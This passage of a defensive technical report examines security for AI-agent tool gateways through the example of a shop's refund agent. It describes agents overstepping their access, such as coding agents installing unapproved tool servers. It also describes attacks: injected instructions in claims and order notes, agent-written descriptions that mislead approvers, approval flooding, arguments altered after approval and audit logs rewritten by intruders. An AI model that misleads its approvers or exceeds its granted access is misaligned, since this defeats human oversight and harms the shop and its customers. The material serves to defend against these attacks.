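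It would help if the layer responded differently depending on which field of a tool's registry entry changes. If only the description changes, the layer can keep showing agents the approved text, and a reviewer can look at the new version when convenient. If the address changes, the layer should stop calls to the tool immediately. It should do the same if the schema changes, because an argument may now mean something else.

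A matching hash shows that a tool's definition is the same, but the code behind it may have changed. If the tool runs on the shop's own machines, the shop can pin the program as well, but it can't do that for a remote server. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), by a researcher at the security company OX Security, points out that a remote server may run entirely different code from its public repository, in which case reviewing the repository reveals little about the tool. Even for downloadable tools, buyers can seldom check where a program came from. Schipper found a build attestation, a signed record of how a package was made, for only 2,122 of the 74,101 servers.

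### Names that no rule covers

Suppose an update to the payment provider's tool server adds `refund_order`, which does the same thing as `issue_refund`. The $100 rule applies only to `issue_refund`, so with a default-allow setting like AGT's, an agent can refund $5,000 by calling `refund_order`. With a default-deny setting, the engine refuses every call to `refund_order` until someone writes a rule for it.

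Deny by default is weaker if the rules that allow actions contain patterns, because whoever names the tools can then choose their permissions. For example, a rule that allows every tool whose name starts with `read_` also allows a tool called `read_and_refund`. Patterns are fairly safe in rules that block or hold actions, where an overly broad match only causes delay.

An attacker can also copy a trusted name. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes research on *tool squatting*, in which someone registers a tool under a misleading identity. If two servers both offer `issue_refund`, the name alone doesn't identify which one the proxy should call. The registry should give each approved pair of server and tool its own identifier, and the rules should use that identifier. The shop could also apply the $100 limit to every tool that a reviewer has marked as able to move money, whatever its name.

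### Grants that outlast their purpose

In December, the shop lets its claims agent issue refunds to get through the Christmas rush. Nobody removes the permission in January. The agent has no reason to use it, so nobody notices until June, when a customer hides an instruction in a claim and the agent pays out. An expiry date on the permission would have prevented this. OpenPort recommends time limits on permissions to make changes without review, and requires revocation to take effect immediately everywhere.

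A grant can also be too broad from the start. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports OX Security's test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Haiku 3.5 model. A malicious server asked for a harmless file, and the user approved with "always allow". The server then asked for a sensitive file and got it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour, and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. A newer model might well have refused, but by Anthropic's account nobody should depend on that. The shop's grants should therefore specify more than the tool. For example, the claims agent's grant could cover refunds of up to $40, only on orders with an open claim, until 31 December.

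The permissions that a tool's maker lists are a poor basis for deciding what to allow. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to learn a task. A skill's author may list the tools it uses. Listing a tool pre-approves it, and in at least one major agent every other tool remains available, so even an accurate list would not restrict the skill. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. That percentage is rough because a language model with an unpublished prompt judged what each skill could do.

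### Listings that show only permitted tools

When an agent asks OpenPort's gateway which tools exist, the answer depends on the agent's permissions. Zhu and colleagues define the tools visible to an agent's integration *a* as

Visible(*a*) = { *t* : Required(*t*) ⊆ Scopes(*a*) and PolicyAllows(*a*, *t*) }

Required(*t*) is the set of permissions that tool *t* needs, and Scopes(*a*) is the set that *a* holds. The first condition requires *a* to hold every permission in Required(*t*). If `issue_refund` needs permission to read orders and permission to pay refunds, a marketing agent with only permission to read orders would not see the tool. The second condition covers further restrictions, such as the shop having switched the tool off.

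If the registry hides `issue_refund` from the marketing agent, an injected instruction to issue a refund has little effect, because the agent's model has no such tool to choose. Someone who steals the agent's credential also learns less about the shop. Error messages must also avoid revealing the tool, since "you may not use `issue_refund`" confirms that it exists.

Hiding a tool doesn't block calls to it, however. A thief who already knows the name `issue_refund` can call that tool without requesting the list of tools. OpenPort therefore checks permissions again when a call arrives and denies any call that they don't explicitly allow.

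### Agents that extend their own access

An agent that can add tools or grants can get around all of these limits, even without bad intentions. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned tool servers that appeared in their training data, including some with high-severity flaws. If the shop's support agent could do the same whenever it lacked a tool, it could add tools that no reviewer had approved.

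In OpenPort, people issue credentials, change policies and approve drafts through a separate administrative interface. The separation works only if that interface rejects the agents' credentials. The shop can test this by using the support agent's key to call every function that changes the registry. The test should include functions that seem only to read or check something, because one of those caused the most serious registry flaw of 2026.

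### CVE-2026-42271 and the test button

LiteLLM, the gateway with the entrance flaws described earlier, lets administrators test a tool server before they save it to the registry. Some MCP servers run on a remote machine, but others are programs on the gateway's own machine that communicate with it through *stdio* (standard input and output). The gateway has to start a stdio server to connect to it. The server's configuration therefore contains a command, with its arguments and environment settings, and the gateway runs this command when an administrator tests the configuration.

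LiteLLM had two endpoints (web addresses that accept requests) for testing configurations. Both accepted a complete configuration from the caller and ran its command with the gateway's own rights. Only an administrator could save a configuration, but anyone with a valid key could test one, so an ordinary user could run any command on the gateway's machine. The attacker didn't have to save the configuration, so an investigator who later checked the registry might find nothing new in it.

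If the shop's layer had this flaw, an intruder would need only the support agent's key to take over the layer. They could then read the payment key and send refunds directly to the provider, bypassing the policy engine.

The flaw affected versions from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7, which restricts the test endpoints to administrators too. In an advisory published on 25 April 2026, LiteLLM told operators who couldn't upgrade to block both endpoints. The CVE Program published its record on 8 May, with a severity of 8.7 out of 10. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on 8 June and, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, gave federal agencies until 22 June to deal with it.

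The score assumes that the attacker has a key, but the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed in *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* that a flaw in Starlette's handling of the Host header removes the need to log in. Together, the two flaws let anyone who can reach a vulnerable gateway run commands on it. Starlette 1.0.1 fixes the Host-header flaw. Help Net Security found no details of the real attacks and no confirmation that they used both flaws, so the attackers may have used stolen or default keys.

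Honeypots run by the Shadowserver Foundation were still recording attempts on 7 November, long after the fix, according to counts relayed by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). However, the 30-day average of 29 was less than half the 90-day average of 65.

Version 1.83.7 fixed both this flaw and LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw, so operators who had upgraded because of the SQL injection were already protected against this flaw when CISA listed it. Operators who had only switched off error logs instead of upgrading were still vulnerable.

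### Image labels that became launch arguments

Docker's MCP gateway runs tool servers in containers, which isolate them from the rest of the machine. The arguments used to launch a container determine how strict that isolation is. Each server is packaged as an image, and the image's maker can attach text labels to it. According to Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners*, an attacker could use a malicious label to add launch arguments and run code on the host machine, outside the container. This flaw, CVE-2026-55887, affected versions 0.21.0 to 0.42.1, and version 0.42.2 fixes it.

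In both the LiteLLM and Docker attacks, data about a tool became part of an instruction to the gateway's machine. The LiteLLM attacker supplied an obvious command, while the Docker attacker supplied what looked like a description. A reviewer who opens an unknown tool to decide whether to admit it may be running its maker's code. The shop should review unknown tools on a separate machine that holds no payment key.

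OX Security and Anthropic disagree about who should fix the underlying problem. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* blames the protocol, and advises developers to assume that outside input to a stdio configuration amounts to running commands. Muncaster reports that Anthropic called the behaviour expected. Anthropic has a point, because nobody can start a local program without running a command, but OX Security's advice is sound either way. Permission to edit or test a stdio entry is permission to run code on the gateway, so the shop should give it to as few people as it gives an administrator's password.

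### What public registries admit

Most companies take at least some tools from public registries, few of which check what they list. OX Security submitted a malicious server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. In September 2026 the company published an analysis of 15,465 listed servers, which shared 5,095 hostnames:

- 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia.
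- 0.45% sent traffic through services that people use to put a personal computer online.
- 2.3% no longer led anywhere, and six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

OX Security, whose report is titled *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance*, sells protection against such risks. Accounts of the method differ, since OX Security's researcher writes of five registries while Muncaster names three. The first figure matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, but a foreign server isn't a flaw, and a company in Berlin may prefer one. The study also examined where servers are, which is little evidence of whether their code is safe.

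The expired domains are the most useful finding, even though there were only six. Suppose the shop's registry contains a parcel-tracking tool whose maker has gone out of business. A stranger buys the domain for $4 and starts receiving customers' names and addresses from the support agent. Pinning the tool's definition doesn't help, because the new owner can copy it exactly. The shop could also pin the server's cryptographic key, or it could remove tools that stop responding before someone else buys their domains.

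Studies that scan the servers' code produce more alarming numbers, but these are hard to trust. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners flag 96.89% of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners often disagreed. Schipper says the dashboards he has seen show the same green for a server that a scanner found clean and one that it never examined. The shop's registry should record which applies.

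### How well does admission review work?

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested how much evidence a reviewer needs. Their system reads the tool's description, records the tool's requests to the operating system, runs the tool with mock services to see what it does, and analyses the source code. Each step adds facts, such as "this tool contacts a server that its description doesn't mention". The system then applies a policy to reject the tool, admit it with restrictions or a warning, or admit it freely.

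The main version of the policy uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver works out what follows from a list of rules. One rule might reject any tool that can both run commands and use the network. The same facts always lead to the same decision, and an auditor can see which rule caused it.

The test used eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants of real ones. The variants kept the originals' descriptions and normal functions but added harmful behaviour, such as sending documents to a stranger.

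| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Plus system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% | 0.77 |
| Plus mock runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% | 0.86 |
| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% | 0.82 |

F1 combines the share of malicious tools that the policy rejected with the share of its rejections that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. With descriptions alone, the policy did no better than chance, as one would expect when malicious tools copy harmless descriptions. Watching the tools run helped a great deal. With source code, the policy caught one more malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones that had good reasons for their powerful functions.

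With 16 tools, the difference between 88% and 81% is a single tool, so the results don't show that reading source code makes review worse. The accuracy figures also don't reflect how the policy treated harmless tools. After the mock runs, it admitted all eight with restrictions, and it gave the two malicious tools it missed restrictions or a warning. An operator would have ten suspect tools with little indication of which two were malicious, and would have to rely on the restrictions to stop them.

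Replacing the logic rules with a language model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same scores once the mock runs were included. A conventional program that used risk scores also matched them at that stage. When given source code, it rejected all eight malicious tools but also five harmless ones. The evidence provided seems to affect the results more than the type of policy does.

ToolGuardian also checks each call in the context of the task. It classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios and the rules together. In a more informative test, they removed the rules about combinations of tools from the conventional program, which then wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. In one example, a database tool and a tool for updating GitHub projects both pass review, but an agent can use them in sequence to copy private records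 to an outside service.

Reviewing tools one at a time misses flaws that arise when tools are combined. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, searched 10,121 MCP servers for flaws and found that 31% of 27,123 reports involved two or more tools on the same server. Most of the reports are unconfirmed, but the researchers reproduced 19 of the 20 combinations they tested. In their main example, one tool refuses dangerous commands and another writes files. An attacker uses the second tool to write a forbidden command into a file, then has the first tool run the file.

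The shop could create the same problem by adding a tool that saves email templates. A rule that searches the text of each `send_email` call for card numbers would miss them if the agent saved the numbers in a template and put only the template's name in the call. A reviewer should compare each new tool with every tool the same agent already has. That takes three comparisons for the support agent's fourth tool, and 40 for a new tool given to an agent that already has 40.

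## What can go wrong where approved actions are carried out?

A refund can still go wrong after the registry and the policy engine handle it correctly, because the money moves only when the tool proxy calls the payment provider. An attacker can try to bypass the proxy and reach the provider directly, or change a refund between its approval and its payment. They can also deceive the supervisor who approves the refund, or misuse the proxy's keys and network access.

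### Keeping the agent from going around the proxy

Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked depends on three conditions at the shop:

- Network rules let the support agent connect only to the layer and its model provider. Without them, an agent that finds a copy of the payment key can call the payment provider itself.
- Only the proxy holds the payment key. If the agent's configuration also contains a copy, one mistake in the network rules is enough to allow unchecked refunds.
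- The payment provider rejects refund requests from every other caller. Otherwise a thief can use a stolen key from a laptop at home, where the shop's network rules have no effect.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* shows how to enforce such conditions on Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines. An agent starts with no permitted network connections, and the operator allows only name lookups and connections to the gateway and the model provider. The tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials. Kubernetes also checks every change an agent requests, so an agent that steals a token and skips the gateway still can't shut a service down by setting its number of copies to zero. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works. The shop could get a similar second check if its payment provider offers keys that work only for refunds, only from the proxy's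 address and only up to a daily maximum.

A tool that the shop runs itself can check whether a call was approved as well as who is making it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that can issue a short-lived signed token containing a hash of the approved call. The tool refuses any call that doesn't match the token, so a thief also needs an approval for that exact call. An outside payment provider would have to add support for such tokens, so the shop can't count on them for `issue_refund`.

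Agents can also pick up credentials as they work. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that receives an email token for one task and still holds it during the next. AGT doesn't track or revoke such tokens, so someone who compromises the agent during the second task can send emails without any check. This can't happen if the proxy keeps the email token, as it does the payment key.

### Where should the check run?

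Developers often run AGT as a library inside the agent's own program. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *AgentKernel* that the agent and the policy engine then share an address space, so code belonging to either can change the other's memory. Even if the library has no bugs, a compromised agent could alter the policies, skip the check or call a tool directly. Son makes the same criticism of safety libraries in general, and adds that the agent's process could change a verdict after the library returns it.

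Microsoft doesn't dispute the point, and recommends containers and network policies underneath AGT.

How much the objection matters depends on what the attacker controls. A hidden line in a customer's email controls only the text the model produces. If the support agent can only use that text to call its three tools, the text can't rewrite the governance library in memory. But a coding agent that runs its own programs in the same process can, and so can a hostile software package that the shop's developers install. A library is therefore a reasonable defence against refunds triggered by injected text, but a poor one against hostile code.

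AgentKernel puts the check in a separate component that controls the only routes to models, tools and storage. It also restricts what each tool's processes may do, using eBPF, a Linux mechanism that runs small programs inside the kernel and has limited support on macOS and Windows. The trusted code includes a language model that classifies content, and an attacker may be able to fool this model. Zou and colleagues have not yet measured AgentKernel's speed or resistance to attack. They acknowledge that it can't check everything if an agent keeps credentials or has another route to its tools, so it depends on the same deployment conditions as an ordinary gateway.

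*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), a research firewall unrelated to ATM-1, combines a library with a gateway. The library intercepts calls inside the agent's process, and a separate service decides whether to allow them. A compromised agent can't edit the policies in that service, but it can still make calls that bypass the library, which the paper's threat model excludes.

### What the tests measured

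Yuan and colleagues' firewall searches the arguments of each call for 22 suspicious patterns, such as database commands hidden in text. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set covering seven categories, but also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries containing an "or" condition. The attacks were assembled from known techniques, so the result is little evidence of how well the firewall would block new ones. A $5,000 refund contains no suspicious text, so the shop would still need its own rule to stop it.

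Son's kernel-level system adds a language model that classifies calls as dangerous or harmless. Son wrote 101 calls and labelled 37 of them dangerous. The full system blocked 30 of these and 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the model, the rules and filters blocked only 10 of the 37. These rules were generic, so the result doesn't show that enforcing a specific rule, such as the $100 limit, requires a model. The model was also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and a current one would probably do better.

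The model check takes about 358 milliseconds, compared with 0.011 milliseconds for everything else, and handles one call at a time, so the system can check about 2.8 calls a second. A refund that uses all three of the shop's tools needs three calls, which limits the system to less than one such refund a second. A busy agent can also delay the others.

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) tested a broker, a separate program that carries out every request from a coding agent. A kernel sandbox blocks the agent's other routes. A simple list of allowed tools let 66 of 74 attacks succeed, and the kind of command sandbox that deployed agents use let 56 succeed. The broker let two succeed and held another 14 for review. Both successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to a permitted address, which is also possible at the shop as long as the agent may contact its model provider. Commey designed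 both the defence and the test set, although ten of the attacks replay publicly disclosed incidents.

| Where the check runs | System | Added time per call | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | AGT | Under 0.1 ms for the rules | Other code in that process |
| In a gateway, with interception in the agent's process | Yuan and colleagues | 8.3 ms | Calls made outside the library |
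| In a broker, with a kernel sandbox around the agent | Commey | 4.0 ms for a request that does nothing, 8.5–18.4 ms for one that starts a program | Data hidden in permitted traffic |
| In the kernel | Son | 0.011 ms for the rules, about 358 ms for the model check | The six paths that Son has not yet covered |

The times come from different machines doing different work, so only the large differences matter. Yuan and colleagues point out that a language model usually takes at least a second to respond, so customers wouldn't notice another 8 milliseconds. Compatibility is therefore a better reason than speed to keep the check inside the agent's process. Commey's broker completed 43 of 46 harmless single operations but only four of seven longer workflows, and a company whose agents stop working will be tempted to switch the protection off.

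### A refund that changes after approval

The support agent proposes a $250 refund for order 1042, and a supervisor approves it. The agent then asks the layer to continue, but with the amount changed to $2,500 in the arguments. If the layer recorded only that the supervisor approved the request, the proxy pays $2,500.

An approved action can go wrong if something changes between the check and the action that depends on it, which security engineers call a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. The problem is old in file systems, but *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey published in July, found only two papers about it in agents. The earlier one, *Mind the Gap* (2025), includes a countermeasure in which a language model rewrites the user's request so that the agent checks the current state immediately before acting. This can help an honest agent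 avoid using stale data, but a compromised agent can ignore the instruction to check.

Common agent frameworks have this flaw. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms for it. Three resisted changes after approval, one resisted some of them, and four resisted none. Two of those four, LangGraph and Agno, execute whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes. An earlier report had listed the affected Agno versions as 2.5.6 to 3.0.9, but the attack still worked in 3.1.3, so an operator who relied on that list would have wrongly believed that upgrading to 3.1.3 fixed the flaw. These results apply to the frameworks' documented approval functions. A team can remove much of the risk by letting only a trusted service resume a paused agent.

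The arguments can also stay the same while what they refer to changes. Commey cites six coding assistants that asked permission to write to a file in the project. The file was a link to another file in the user's home directory, but the approval dialog showed only the link's name. The shop would have the same problem if its supervisor approved a refund "to the customer's saved card" and a thief changed the saved card before the payment. The approval should therefore identify the specific card.

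### What an approval has to cover

The remedy is to bind the supervisor's approval to one exact action, much as ATM-1's engine does with its own decisions. The layer stores these items with the approval and signs the whole record:

| Item | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hash of the tool, order number, amount, currency and card | The agent changes $250 to $2,500, or substitutes another order. |
| Policy version | The shop lowers the supervisor's limit to $200, but an older approval for $250 still goes through. |
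| Expiry time | Someone uses a forgotten approval three weeks later. |
| Single-use identifier | The agent submits the same approval ten times and collects $2,500. |

The same refund must always produce the same hash. One program might write the amount as 250 and another as 250.0, so the layer converts every call to a standard form before hashing it. Kodathala and colleagues found that AGT writes some decimal numbers in a nonstandard way, so a checker written in another programming language would compute a different hash for three of their five samples. The checker would then refuse a valid approval, but the error would not make it accept a false one. The shop can avoid this mismatch by storing amounts in whole cents.

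Storing the approved call and executing that copy is safer still. The agent then submits only the approval's identifier, so it can't change the arguments. Kodathala and colleagues' own gateway works this way, and it refuses the call if the agent sends arguments that don't match the stored ones.

The order of the final checks also matters. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which, like the stronger version of OpenPort, binds an approval to the current state of the data. It first checks that the approval has not expired and that the state has not changed, then marks the approval as used, in one indivisible step, before starting anything irreversible. If two copies of the proxy receive the same approval at once, only one can claim it, whereas both could pay if they marked the approval as used only after paying.

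The connection can still fail after the proxy marks the approval as used and sends the refund, but before the provider replies. The proxy then can't tell whether the money moved. Retrying could pay the customer twice, while giving up could leave them without a refund. Many payment providers accept an identifier with each request and ignore repeats, so the proxy can send the approval's identifier and retry safely.

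Binding approvals to the policy version means that every policy edit cancels all pending approvals, even if the edit is unrelated to refunds. The shop could instead check the stored call against the current policy just before payment. This catches refunds above the lowered limit without cancelling unrelated approvals.

In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, changing the arguments, replaying an approval and extending a standing permission to a new recipient succeeded every time against approvals that didn't name the action. All three attacks failed against their gateway. AGT's newer approval design also resisted changed arguments and accepted each approval only once. The shop can therefore keep AGT and have approvals tied to specific actions, although the objection about shared memory still applies if the approval code runs in the agent's process.

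### Tired and misled approvers

A supervisor can misunderstand what an action does, even when the proxy carries it out exactly as approved. Many systems show the supervisor a description written by the agent, and a compromised agent can write a false one.

Kodathala and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a report to the user's boss and adds a hidden copy for an attacker. The agent's description of the action mentions only the boss. The researchers gave that description to 15 current language models acting as approvers, and all of them approved. The same models all refused when they were then shown a card that the gateway had generated from the actual call, with both recipients in the title.

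In a larger set of 23 attacks, the models refused 30% when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card, mainly because the test emails contained obvious placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, the rate would have been 2%.

The evidence on human approvers is much weaker, because the study used only simulated ones. A simulated approver that compared the displayed action with the user's task let through 54% of attacks when the agent wrote the description and 3% when the gateway generated the card. But the card also displayed the agent's explanation, labelled as untrusted, and a simulated approver that treated the explanation as true still let through 54%. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. The shop should leave it out, since its supervisor can decide most refunds from the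 order, the amount and the customer's history.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, found a similar effect in web browsers that agents control. Their card takes the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit, and the browser checks the action again before sending it. Attacks succeeded in 68–100% of cases without the card, depending on the model, and in none with it. The benchmark had only 24 scenarios, though, and its approvers were simulated too.

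Even a description that includes every fact can mislead through its layout. In MCP, a tool server can ask the user a question through a feature called elicitation. Kodathala and colleagues sent a message containing 400 blank characters, enough to push text off a small screen, and the MCP software delivered it unchanged. They also produced identical approval requests for payments of 10 and 10,000. The MCP specification directs sensitive questions to a separate web page instead. A safe approval screen shows invisible characters, warns when it shortens a long value and uses labels that the agent can't imitate.

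An attacker can also flood the supervisor with requests in the hope that one is wrongly approved. Suppose the supervisor wrongly approves 2% of fraudulent refunds. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. None of the seven frameworks in which Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding limited the number of requests within a run. Their own gateway allows one pending request per session and three per approver, and locks out the requester after three refusals. At the shop, the lockout would reduce the chance to about 6%. But it would also let a thief shut down the support agent by provoking three refusals, so the shop should lock out the customer account instead. Even with the limits on, flooding succeeded 45–60% of the time in the simulations.

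Approvers who want fewer prompts may choose "allow similar actions". In a simulation where the approver accepted 30% of requests without reading them, this option raised one attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because a single unread approval also covered later actions. The shop could allow such standing approvals for repeated emails but not for payments.

Finally, the approval must come from the supervisor. Kodathala and colleagues point to an agent in *Agents of Chaos* that asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, and both times got it from the stranger who had requested the reset. The shop should collect approvals on a page the agent can't reach, after a login the agent can't perform. It also has to control who registers approvers' login keys. If a new supervisor hasn't registered a key yet, a compromised agent may be able to register its own in the supervisor's name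 and approve its own refunds.

### One proxy with many keys

Keeping credentials away from agents concentrates them in the proxy. An intruder who takes over the shop's proxy gets the payment key, the email password and access to the order database.

Encrypting stored credentials helps only if the master key is kept somewhere else. Cullis encrypts the credentials it uses for model providers. In the version it described in May 2026, the master key came from a setting on the gateway's machine or, if the gateway generated the key itself, from the gateway's database. In the second case, a thief who copies the database gets both the encrypted credentials and the key that decrypts them. Cullis suggests supplying the master key from a separate secrets manager. This protects the credentials in a stolen backup, but an intruder who controls the running gateway can still use them, because the gateway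 has to decrypt them for every call.

Dividing the credentials is better. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives each tool server its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs. If the shop runs `issue_refund` and `send_email` as separate programs under separate accounts, a flaw in the email program doesn't expose the payment key.

The proxy can also use credentials on behalf of the wrong caller. In Tuskira's gateway, a profile determines which tools a caller may use, and the gateway adds the real credentials to permitted calls. Pogorelec reports that a caller whose gateway key has no fixed profile can name any profile in its request. Anyone who obtains such a key can therefore use any tool that at least one profile allows, without stealing the real credentials. Operators can prevent this by tying each gateway key to one profile.

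### Requests to internal addresses

The shop might add a tool that opens links to customers' photos of broken goods. The proxy would then fetch addresses that strangers choose, from inside the shop's network. A thief could send a link to an internal administration page instead of a photo. On a rented cloud server, the link could point to the metadata address, an internal address where programs on that server can often get its cloud credentials. This attack, called *server-side request forgery*, works because internal systems often trust requests from other machines on the same network.

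Tuskira's gateway always blocks the metadata address. By default, it also blocks private addresses and the loopback range, which refers to the gateway's own machine. The configuration file for local testing, however, allows connections to the host machine and the loopback range. Tuskira tells operators to remove these exceptions on shared systems, but someone who copies the test setup into production may leave them in.

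Cullis uses a list of permitted domains for each tool, and an empty list permits none. This is stricter than blocking known bad addresses, but impractical for a tool that must open any link a customer sends. The shop could avoid the problem by having customers upload their photos directly.

A link can also lead to a different server after the proxy has checked it. The name in the link may refer to a public server during the check and to an internal one a moment later, or a harmless page may redirect the proxy elsewhere. The proxy should look up the name once, check the resulting address, connect to that same address, and repeat these steps for every redirect.

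### Hostile text in tool results

An attacker can also influence the agent through the data a tool returns. Suppose a customer writes "a manager has already approved a $95 refund" in an order's delivery notes. The agent calls `read_order`, reads the note and proposes the refund. Every component has worked correctly, and the refund is under the limit.

Cullis forwards whatever a tool returns and leaves any filtering to its customers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends that the gateway limit the size of results, remove formatting that attackers use to hide instructions and label where the text came from. The paper treats these measures as helpful but not a security boundary. That seems right, because the sentence about the manager contains nothing a filter could recognise as an attack.

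Removing unneeded text is more reliable than trying to recognise hostile text. The support agent needs the price, date and delivery status to decide on a refund, so the proxy can return only those fields and drop the notes. If the agent needs free text, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* suggests splitting the work between two agents. One reads untrusted text but can't change anything, and the other can propose changes but receives only a structured summary. For the shop, the summary could contain an order number and one of five complaint types. A hostile note could still make the first agent choose the wrong complaint type, but it couldn't pass an instruction to the second.

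Results can also contain secrets. If the payment provider's error message repeats the key it received, the proxy may pass the key to the agent, which defeats the purpose of keeping it in the proxy. The proxy should remove credentials from every result, including error messages.

### When the policy engine is down

Cullis, like AGT, fails closed in some situations but not in others. It can request a policy decision from an outside service, and it denies the call if the service doesn't respond within five seconds. But if a rule in its built-in engine causes an error, Cullis logs a warning and falls back to an older list of permitted agents and tools.

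Suppose the shop writes its $100 limit as a rule in that engine, while the older fallback list lets the support agent use `issue_refund` for any amount. An attacker who finds an argument that makes the rule fail could then get a $5,000 refund. The fallback list should therefore be at least as strict as the rules it replaces, and it should not include any payment tools.

Son's system instead denies every tool call if its language model is unavailable. This is safe for payments, but it also stops `read_order`. The shop could let `read_order` continue under simple rules, put new refunds in a queue and tell customers to expect a delay. When the engine recovers, it should evaluate each queued refund again, because the order or the policy may have changed. The proxy should also release the queue gradually so that the backlog doesn't bring the engine down again.

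A long outage can also lead people to create a permanent bypass. If hundreds of customers are waiting, a developer may put the payment key in the support agent's configuration as a temporary fix and forget to remove it. A better emergency plan lets two supervisors issue refunds directly through the payment provider's website, using their own accounts and a daily limit. The agent never gets the key, and the shop can compare the provider's list of payments with its own records the next morning.

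The shop also needs a way to stop the agent when the layer has failed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a kill switch that revokes the agent's identity and closes its gateway sessions. This stops the agent only if it has no other route to its tools and the gateway still enforces the revocation. If an intruder controls the gateway, the shop has to cancel the payment key at the provider, so someone on duty needs a provider login that doesn't depend on the layer.

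## Can the audit record be trusted after an attack?

Suppose an intruder controlled the shop's layer for one night, and the shop has since cancelled its payment key. The shop now has to find out which refunds the intruder made and whose credentials the intruder used. The audit store should contain this information, but the intruder could probably write to it.

### What an investigator has to prove

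For each refund, an investigator needs to show who requested it, what the engine decided and under which policy version, what the proxy sent, and how the payment provider replied. The policy version matters because the refund limit may have changed since then. Without the provider's reply, the investigator can't tell whether the money moved.

ATM-1's sample audit entry, from AEGIS, contains the agent, the decision, the policy version and a risk score, but not the amount or the result. An investigator would also need the original request and a separate execution report. A draft internet standard for agent identity from September 2026 has a similar gap. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum could show that the agent issued a refund,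 but not how large it was.

Tallam would record much more, including the full chain of delegation, the policy clauses behind the decision and identifiers that link the record to earlier and later steps. An investigator can then run the same inputs through a clean copy of the engine. If the decision differs, someone may have tampered with the original.

The record should include refused requests too. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), another internet draft, proposes recording each authorization decision, because a log of actions omits denials and unused approvals. For example, a list of payments would omit the five held requests from the attacker who found the shop's $100 limit by trial and error.

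### A hash chain over three refunds

In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash of the record before it. If *r*<sub>i</sub> is record number *i* and H is the hash function, then

*h*<sub>i</sub> = H(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *r*<sub>i</sub>)

For an example that is easy to check by hand, let each hash be the last three digits of (3 × the previous hash + the order number + the amount). The chain starts from 0.

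| Record | Order | Amount | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1041 | $60 | 0 | 101 |
| 2 | 1042 | $90 | 101 | 435 |
| 3 | 1043 | $75 | 435 | 423 |

An intruder changes the amount in record 2 from $90 to $20. The verifier calculates 3 × 101 + 1042 + 20 = 1365, which gives a hash of 365. The record contains the hash 435, so verification fails at record 2. If the intruder also replaces 435 with 365 there, record 2 passes, but verification fails at record 3, which still lists 435 as the previous hash.

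An attacker could easily defeat this toy hash, because raising the order number by 70 would hide the missing $70. Real systems such as AGT and Cullis use SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same SHA-256 hash.

### What the chain misses

An intruder who can rewrite the whole store then puts 365 into record 3 as the previous hash and calculates the record's new hash, 213. All three records now verify. SHA-256 requires no secret, so a short script could do the same for a million records.

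An insider who tampers with the log can keep the chain intact by recomputing the rest of it, although Cullis says that tampering would break the chain. The gateway's database rejects changes to existing audit rows, but an administrator can remove that restriction, and anyone with full control of the machine can edit the database file directly. The threat model for the acacian/aegis software acknowledges that such an attacker could rewrite the software's entire chain, and recommends sending the logs to another system.

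The newest records are even easier to remove. If the intruder deletes record 3, the other two still form a valid chain that ends in 435. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a governance layer for AI agents that design genetic material, explains that removing records from the end of a valid chain always leaves a valid chain. AEGIS is therefore wrong to say that ATM-1's verification succeeds only if nobody has deleted or modified a record.

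### Keys, signatures and outside copies

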